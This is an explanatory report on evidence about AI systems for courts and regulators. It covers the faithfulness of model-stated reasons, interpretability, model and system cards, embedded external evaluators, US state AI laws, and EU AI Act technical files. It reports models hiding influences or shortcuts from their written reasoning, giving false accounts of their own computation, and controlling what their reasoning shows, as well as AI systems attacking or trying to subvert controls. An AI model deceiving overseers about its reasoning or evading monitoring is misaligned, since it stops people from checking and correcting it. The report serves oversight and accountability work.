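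Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, a publisher could sue over the answers alone and might not have to prove anything about the model's weights.

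### A model's stated reasons as evidence

Unlike a credit score, a language model can answer the question "why?" in fluent prose. Suppose a bank has a language model review the file of the refused loan applicant, and the model recommends refusal, citing her past default. She suspects that her postcode counted against her, and her lawyer wants to know whether the written reason rules that out.

If a bank asks a model to explain a recommendation it has already made, the model produces a plausible explanation. That explanation is another output of the same network, so it doesn't establish why the model made the recommendation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence because the answer can depend on it, but it may omit things that affected the result.

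In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

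Those models are long out of date, and the percentages are little guide to current ones, but the problem remains. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which developers accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then wrote about shortcuts less often, and a larger share of the shortcuts it took went unmentioned. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

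If the model wrote that the applicant's postcode made her a bad risk, a court should treat that as good evidence against the bank, or at least as a strong reason to investigate. But it should not take a text that mentions only the default as proof that the postcode played no part. A US lender that simply copies the model's stated reasons into a rejection letter therefore cannot know whether it has named the factors "actually considered", as the credit rules require.

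Her lawyer can get better evidence by running the model again. An expert could submit her file 200 times, half with her real postcode and half with a different one. Repetition is necessary because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If the model recommends refusal 80 times out of 100 with her postcode and 50 times out of 100 with the other, the postcode affects the recommendation, whatever reasons the model gave. The test is possible only if the bank has kept the prompt, the settings and the exact version of the model, and if that version still runs.

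A language model is easier to examine than a human decision-maker in one respect, because an expert can give it the same case again with one fact changed. Nobody could rerun Loomis's sentencing, for example, without the risk scores.

### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers are also trying to read a model's reasons from its internal signals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that corresponded to Texas. When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is stronger evidence of how the model worked than a SHAP chart, because the researchers changed an intermediate step and the answer changed as they had predicted.

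The same study found that the model gave a false explanation of how it added two numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of internal signals to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A court could in principle use this kind of research to check whether a model's stated reasons for refusing a loan are true.

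The method was far from ready for that. The team got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of their work was on short prompts. They traced a simplified copy of the model that matched the original imperfectly, and they had to interpret each pattern themselves. Methods have improved since early 2025, but the UK AI Security Institute concluded in December 2026 that other methods cannot fully replace visible reasoning.

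A judge applying the usual tests for expert evidence would want to know how often such an analysis finds an influence that isn't there, and how often it misses a real one. Nobody has established either rate for a loan file of several pages. Missed influences are especially important to the applicant, because if the bank's expert finds no internal signal for her postcode, the signal may be absent or the method may have missed it.

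For now, internal evidence is most useful as support for a test of the model's behaviour. If changing the postcode changes the recommendation, and switching off an internal signal that responds to postcodes removes the difference, the two findings strengthen each other. Internal evidence would have added little in the GEMA case, because the judges already had the lyrics in the chatbot's answers and did not need to know which weights had produced them.

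Limited access is a further obstacle. Anyone can type a song title into a chatbot, but tracing the underlying model's internal signals requires its weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their most advanced models. The first internal analysis a court sees may therefore come from the developer being sued.

### A lawsuit about future models

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a US consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

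Smith and the Munich judges examined finished models, but the San Francisco judge has to consider models that nobody has built yet, which have no outputs to compare or weights for an expert to inspect. The leaders' warnings make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy. But these warnings are opinions with no error rate, and the companies can reply that the same leaders believe careful development will reduce the risk.

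Tests of existing models are firmer evidence, for instance of whether they try to get around safety controls. Predicting the next generation's behaviour from those tests is a forecast, and the experts will probably disagree about it far more than Farid and Brox did about Stable Diffusion. The judge may be able to avoid part of the forecast by asking whether the companies are acting unfairly today, for example by training a more capable model before they can reliably monitor the present one.

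Smith's method would still help. The judge could order the two sides' experts to write down together what current models have done in tests, then list separately what they predict about future ones. For each prediction, the experts could also state what result from an existing model would change their minds, because the court has no way to check an expert's opinion if the expert cannot name such a result.

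## What model cards and system cards tell an outsider

A judge can order experts to answer questions about a model, but a regulator or legislator often has to start with what the developer has chosen to publish. For many models this is a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Developers of the most advanced models publish system cards, which are much longer and also cover safety tests and risks.

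### The original form

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine headings.

| Heading | What the developer should write there |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, and whom to contact |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well the model works |
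| Metrics | Which error rates the card gives and why, and the score that counts as a "yes" |
| Evaluation data | Which data the developer used for testing, and why |
| Training data | The same for training, or at least the mix of groups if the data are secret |
| Quantitative analyses | Test results for each factor, and for combinations such as older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and attempts to reduce them |
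| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, and further tests needed |

The researchers use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why combinations of race and gender matter. The judges reasoned that the company employed many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in the factory. Separate error rates for women and for Black people can similarly hide a model's high error rate for Black women.

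In the "Factors" section of a model card, developers list what might affect the model's accuracy and, separately, what they tested. A regulator can compare the two lists to see what the developer suspected but did not check.

The researchers hoped that people affected by a model would also use its card, for example to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better. A card for the lender's model could show the refused applicant that the model makes more mistakes about people of her age, but not why it gave her a bad score.

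### A card for a smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a neural network that decides whether a person in a picture is smiling. They tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and reported four error rates by age and gender: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong). With all groups combined, each rate was between 4% and 14%.

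The network missed a larger share of smiles among men than among women. Its false discovery rate, the share of faces it labelled as smiling that were not, was much higher for older men than for any other group. This rate depends on how many people in a group smile as well as on how well the network reads their faces, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the network is bad at reading older men's faces. If the network missed 10% of smiles and mislabelled 5% of unsmiling faces in each of two groups of 1,000 people, its false discovery rate would be higher in the group with fewer smiles.

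| | Half the group smiles | A fifth of the group smiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling people it labels correctly | 450 of 500 | 180 of 200 |
| Unsmiling people it labels as smiling | 25 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong | 5% | 18% |

The network classifies both groups equally well, but its "smiling" labels are wrong more than three times as often in the second group. A regulator who sees a high false discovery rate should therefore check the false positive rate for the same group before concluding that the network is at fault.

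If an employer used this network to judge the mood of job applicants in video interviews, the card would give a regulator good grounds to object. The developers wrote that the network is not suitable for detecting emotion, because the labels in its training data describe how a face looks, not what the person feels. The network would also miss men's smiles more often than women's.

The regulator would still not know whether the network works equally well for Black and white applicants. The developers listed race and skin type as relevant but could not compare results across these groups, because the photographs had no such labels. They also did not test the network on webcam footage of ordinary people. Even the results by age and gender depend on strangers' guesses about the celebrities in the photographs. The regulator would need a test on the employer's own videos to settle these questions.

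A second card compares two versions of a program that detects abusive comments. The earlier version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated those comments more equally. A regulator who relies on a card should check that it describes the version in use.

### Datasheets for the data

The smile detector's developers could not test for race because of a gap in their data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document that would reveal such gaps earlier. In the electronics industry, even the simplest component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Under the proposal, every dataset would also come with a datasheet, explaining why and how the data was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for.

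According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the form's questions include whether the dataset contains every possible case or only a sample. For data about people, they also cover whether the data identifies groups, for example by gender or race, and whether the information came from the people themselves or from third parties. An honest answer to the first question about the lender's old loans would show that the records include only people who got a loan.

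### From two pages to two hundred

A two-page model card can cover a smile detector because it does only one thing. A language model can write software, give medical advice and work on its own for hours, so its developer has to report on many more tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Few legislators will read that much, so they need a way to find the evidence for its main conclusion.

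In its August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, for example, OpenAI concluded that neither of the two models in the update reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It therefore kept the same safeguards as before.

To check this, a reader first needs the definition of "High", which is in a separate document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the threshold if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The reader can then look for the tests that measure this, and ask what result would have led OpenAI to the opposite conclusion. No test score is equivalent to "as good as a mid-career engineer", so OpenAI's staff have to use their judgment at some point, and a good system card makes clear where they did.

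The reader should also check the test settings. OpenAI let the models reason as much as possible when it measured their abilities, to find the upper limit. For safety tests, such as those for forbidden content, it used the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these cover most use. Both choices are defensible, but the safety results do not show how the models behave when they reason for longer.

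### Tracing "very low" to a staff survey

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which set out its arguments about catastrophic risk. In February 2026, it judged that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, checked the argument.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few participants and answer options, and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its wider argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

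METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So the conclusion was right, but the report did not justify it. Somebody who learned only that METR agreed would miss this, and might trust the next report too much.

A reader doesn't need engineering knowledge to ask how many people answered a survey, or what happened to the blank answers. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on unpublished material, including answers to more than two dozen of METR's questions.

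### How complete the documents are

Many developers never write a card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Only 42.8% of the models there had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers usually described the training but often left the sections on limitations, test results and environmental impact empty. Overseers most need the limitations and test results.

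*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked a smaller set of 100 cards from the same site and found better coverage of test results. More than 90% of the cards covered how the developers measured performance, but only about 60% listed uses to avoid, and about 20% discussed interpretability. The difference from the 2024 figures may simply reflect which 100 cards the researchers picked.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the largest developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies, so it does not prove that each company became more secretive. Developers usually published results on their models' abilities and risks, but gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. They also rarely reported how much the test questions overlapped with the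 training data. Such overlap can inflate a score.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores individual answers more strictly than a casual reader might. It gives OpenAI no points for its account of how it acquired training data. OpenAI said it used "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. That description probably fits most large language models, and it would not tell a songwriter whether OpenAI used her lyrics.

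The Index measures disclosure, not safety. A company could describe a dangerous model fully and score well.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires some of these publications. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks and the role outside evaluators played in it. A system card can serve as this report.

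Companies may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This ban is probably the law's most useful provision, because it lets the state's attorney general challenge a card that misrepresents the evidence. But the law sets no minimum standard for the tests, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that.

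New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Courts could still strike down both laws, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

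Neither law would cover COMPAS or the lender's model, which are far too small. The EU AI Act does cover credit scoring, but it requires a technical file that mainly authorities see.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The usual objection to model cards and system cards is that developers are assessing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and recommended outside audits as well.

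Outsiders used to test models mainly just before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do serious harm meanwhile. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring, which nobody can examine by testing the model. Apollo gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems that occurred well before a model reached its final version.

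In October 2026, Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices with access similar to its own staff's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions METR publishes, but Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

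A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward
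- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception
- Goodfire will analyse signals inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers

Apollo's assignment should be the easiest for a legislator to follow, because Apollo tests four specific claims, including that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

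Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for its six-week project. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, but it approves which staff may take part. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although no outsider can test them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

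OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

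### How much a redacted report can prove

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large report from inside Anthropic, shows what these terms mean in practice. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

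Even so, the report corrected an impression that the public could not have corrected alone. In August, Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

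A small redaction can also matter. When METR reviewed OpenAI's testing of the model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked it to delete a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft. METR (2025) wrote that the deletion did not change its conclusions. But the comparison concerned how OpenAI had responded to advice to make its risk thresholds clearer, and without it readers were less able to judge that response for themselves.

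In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that discussion of audits has got ahead of the science. An accountant checks a company's figures against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She argues that the field cannot develop such methods if it has to rely on opaque judgment. This is a strong argument for publishing test designs and results, but a weaker one for publishing details that would help a competitor build a more powerful model.

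Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that the assessors are independent at all. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from the inside, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in the same month Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a British AI safety institute.

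METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence is a reason to doubt that it simply approves what it sees. But a company can still withdraw its permission for an evaluation. A law could solve this problem by giving evaluators a right of access.

In November, a committee of the UK House of Commons tried to get the missing evidence by asking Anthropic for the full METR report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the removed material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11.

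His request is reasonable. Anthropic wants to keep the material from competitors, and letting a committee read it in private would not give it to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a similar solution for secret credit scores. Committee members would probably need METR's staff to take them through the evidence. METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

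## What the EU AI Act requires in a technical file

The House of Commons committee had to ask Anthropic for the evidence that METR could not publish, but the EU AI Act will let authorities demand such evidence for high-risk systems. The provider (the body that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must write a technical file before the first sale and keep it up to date. *Article 11* requires the file to show that the system meets the Act's rules, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight, and to be clear enough for officials to assess this.

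Providers do not have to comply with the technical file requirement until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirement to these dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text.

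Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs. The program reads each applicant's CV and a short questionnaire, then gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100. An employer with 200 applicants invites the 20 with the highest scores to an interview. The company trained the program on the records of 30,000 call-centre workers, each with a manager's rating after a year in the job. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

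### The nine items

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file.

| Item | What the provider writes | What an inspector could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. General description | The purpose, the version, the equipment it runs on and what recruiters see on the screen | Whether employers use it for other jobs, or use a version the file does not cover |
| 2. Elements and development | How the program works, the training data, human oversight, test reports and security | Whether the data and tests suit call-centre hiring |
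| 3. Monitoring and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, and foreseeable harms such as discrimination | Whether the program misses good applicants in one group more often |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures of accuracy suit this program | Whether another measure would look much worse |
| 5. Risk management | The risks the provider found and what it did about them | Whether it tested for every risk it listed |
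| 6. Changes | Relevant changes since the first version | Whether the tests are older than the latest change |
| 7. Standards | The official EU standards it followed, or its own solutions | Whether the solutions cover every requirement |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of its formal statement that the program complies | Who takes legal responsibility |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How it will collect and review results from employers | Whether it is following its own plan |

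Item 2, the longest, requires the provider to name any pre-trained model it got from another company and explain how it modified the model. If the provider plans to retrain the program every month on new ratings, it must describe those changes in advance.

Item 4 can help an inspector spot a misleading figure. If only 10% of applicants would do the job well, a program that rejected everybody would be right 90% of the time. An inspector who finds "90% accurate" in the file should therefore ask how many good applicants the program rejected.

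Smaller companies may cover the same items in a simplified form, which the Commission must design. The July amendments extended this option to small mid-cap companies, which have fewer than 750 employees. The form may save a small company a lot of work, but the number of employees is a poor guide to the harm a program can do, since a company with ten employees could rank a million applicants a year.

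### The closest thing to an explanation

Under item 2(b), the provider must describe the program's "general logic", the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the program is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". This global explanation is the part of the file that comes closest to explaining how the program behaves.

Engineers normally use "parameters" to mean a model's weights, and no provider can describe the relevance of each of a million weights. The provider will probably describe the inputs instead, saying for example that call-centre experience counts most and typing speed least. The inspector should ask how the provider ranked the inputs. If it averaged SHAP shares over many applicants, the ranking depends on the comparison group and on how the method handled related inputs.

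What the program optimises for is easier to understand and probably more revealing. This program predicts managers' ratings, so the inspector can ask whether managers rated some groups unfairly. Under item 2(d), the provider must also explain how it obtained and selected its data. Only people who were hired have ratings, so the program learned nothing from rejected applicants. The lender's model likewise learned nothing from refused borrowers.

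The provider writes the technical file before anybody has applied, so the file cannot explain any individual score. A rejected applicant may be able to ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86, but the employer can give a good one only if the program can produce the necessary information. Items 2(e) and 3 require the provider to describe the technical features that help employers interpret the scores, so an inspector can see which features the employer had available.

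### Checking a claim about accuracy

Item 2(g) requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. These reports can change how a reader interprets a figure elsewhere in the file.

Suppose the provider reports under item 3 that the program misses 5% of good applicants under 55 and 10% of good applicants who are older. The program misses someone when it ranks them too low for an interview even though they earned a good rating in the test data. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, because the test report shows that the older group contained only 40 people, four of whom the program missed. If the true rate were 5% for both groups, four or more misses would still occur in a group of that size about one time in seven. The true rate for older people could also be as high as 20%. The inspector can't tell from these figures whether the program treats older applicants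 fairly, but has good grounds to demand a larger test.

There may be no figures for ethnicity, because employers often don't record it. The July amendments allow a provider to process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and the provider protects the data and deletes it afterwards. A provider that reports no results by ethnic group should be able to explain why it did not use this exception.

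Annex IV doesn't set a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. An inspector who thinks that missing 10% of good older applicants is too much has to justify that view using the Act's general requirements.

### What the employer receives

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the employer gets instructions for use, but not the technical file itself. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover the program's purpose, the accuracy the employer can expect, circumstances that could reduce it, known risks and the maintenance the program needs. They need to include results for particular groups only "when appropriate", which gives the provider some room to leave those results out, though it is hard to see when they would be inappropriate for a hiring program.

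The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the program's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* suggests that explanation techniques can help providers meet this requirement. A provider might add a SHAP chart to every score. In the experiments with members of the public, people often followed wrong advice more readily when given such explanations, so a recruiter with a chart may be no better at spotting a bad score than one without.

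A specific warning would probably help more. The provider could write that it tested the program on very few people over 55, or that the program tends to underrate applicants who are changing careers. The recruiter could then read those applicants' CVs before rejecting them.

### Logs

*Article 12* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act lists minimum contents: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring software, but a useful log would contain at least the program's version, the applicant's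 data and the score.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs are inadequate where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor human oversight. In the hiring example, a log could show that an applicant scored 43 and that a recruiter clicked "reject" two seconds later. It would not show whether the recruiter had read her CV beforehand, which might be the most important step. The two-second gap would suggest that the recruiter had not, especially if the same recruiter rejected 150 people at that speed.

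Logs can also be deleted long before the technical file. The provider must keep the file for ten years after putting the system on the market, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. Member states decide how the file stays available if the provider goes bankrupt. Providers must keep logs for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, and the same minimum applies to deployers. If an applicant complains after eight months, the authority may be able to establish how the program generally worked but not what score she got. Employers would be wise to keep logs for as long as applicants can bring a discrimination claim, where data protection law allows it.

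### Who examines the file

Perhaps nobody outside the company will examine the technical file for hiring software before the first sale. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* lets providers in most high-risk areas, including employment and credit scoring, assess their own systems. According to the guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, the provider checks that the quality management system and the file exist, and that the design and the monitoring plan match the file. The provider then signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The marking on a hiring program therefore shows the provider's own judgment that the program complies, which an independent expert may not have checked.

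Biometric systems can face a stricter check by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. A provider can avoid this only if it has followed official standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the relevant requirements. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the file, has access to the training and test data, and can demand more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model, including its weights. The Commission can extend this procedure to hiring software, and may have reason to do so if self-assessment lets bad programs through.

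A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Monthly retraining does not count as such a modification if the provider described it in the original file, so an inspector should check how much change that description allows.

Once the program is on sale, oversight passes to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU rules. For a lender's own AI, the authority is normally the lender's financial supervisor. *Article 74* of the Act gives these authorities full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as they need it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient.

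It makes sense to test a neural network before reading its code, because the code reveals little. EU product law also lets authorities obtain product samples, even under a cover identity. An inspector could presumably open an account as an ordinary employer and submit 500 pairs of CVs, identical except for a year of parental leave. If the program gives the CV with the leave a lower score in 430 of the pairs, the leave clearly affects the score, whatever the provider wrote under item 2(b).

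National equality bodies can use the file too. Under the amended Article 77, they can get the documents they need for their work from the market surveillance authority, in accessible language. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the program discriminates, they can ask the authority to organise a test.

### What the public can see

The technical file is not public. The authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. The Act gives a rejected applicant no right to read the file, but she can complain to the authority and ask it to examine the file.

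The public will have a database of high-risk systems instead of access to the technical file. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the provider of the hiring program to enter the provider's name, the program's purpose, the countries where it is on sale, and a "basic and concise" description of the inputs and how the program works. The provider must also upload the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions will probably be the most informative part of the entry because they contain accuracy figures and known limits. The test reports, training data and reasons for the design stay in the file.

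*Article 71* makes most entries in the EU database of high-risk AI systems public and requires them to be easy to navigate. Entries on law enforcement and migration go into a restricted section. Public bodies must register that they use a high-risk system. Private employers do not have to, but they must tell applicants that they use one. An applicant would also need the system's name to find its entry.

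Providers that claim an exception because their system does only a narrow task, such as sorting CVs by language, must still register. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups attacked it as a possible loophole. The final amendments kept the registration but removed the summary of the provider's reasons, so the public will be able to see which exception a provider relies on but not why it thinks the exception applies.

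Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not set up the database of high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027. The amendments did not postpone the article containing the duty to register, so companies might in theory have had to register by August 2026. This reading is doubtful, however, because the amendments did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems. The European Commission already has a page titled *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, which is labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept.

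### Models that other companies build on

The provider of the hiring program might have built it on another company's large language model instead of training its own network. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose model, and its developer has had separate duties under Article 53 since August 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

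The developer must write documentation that the authorities can request. The items listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XI* include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and number of parameters, along with the training method, the data, and the computing power and energy used. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must add their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

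Annex XII contains a shorter list of information that the developer must give to companies that build on the model, so that they understand its abilities and limits well enough to meet their own duties. But the developer cannot know how well the model ranks call-centre applicants, and a statement that it trained the model to predict text would not help an inspector much. The provider of the hiring program still has to test the finished program on call-centre applicants.

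Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. They must also have a copyright policy, but do not have to publish it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, provides a template for the summary. Most free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties.

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks each entry as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Developers that sign the Code fill in the form when they release a model and update it afterwards. The authorities get the information marked for them only when they ask for it, and the Code merely encourages developers to consider publishing some of it. Developers of the riskiest models can also sign the safety chapter,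 which requires them to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. Some of this information will overlap with the model cards and system cards that developers already publish voluntarily.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

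The July amendments also put the AI Office in charge of many systems built on the provider's own model. If OpenAI sold a hiring program based on one of its models, for example, the AI Office would supervise it instead of a national authority. Its officials could enter the company's premises in the EU, question staff and record their answers. They could also order the company to provide access to the program and "explanations" of it, and fine the company for misleading answers. The provider decides how to explain the program in the technical file, but officials questioning the company can ask again if they don't understand an explanation.

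### The missing standards

Much of the file's value depends on technical standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could specify how to measure accuracy across age groups, or how many older applicants a test must include.

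The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

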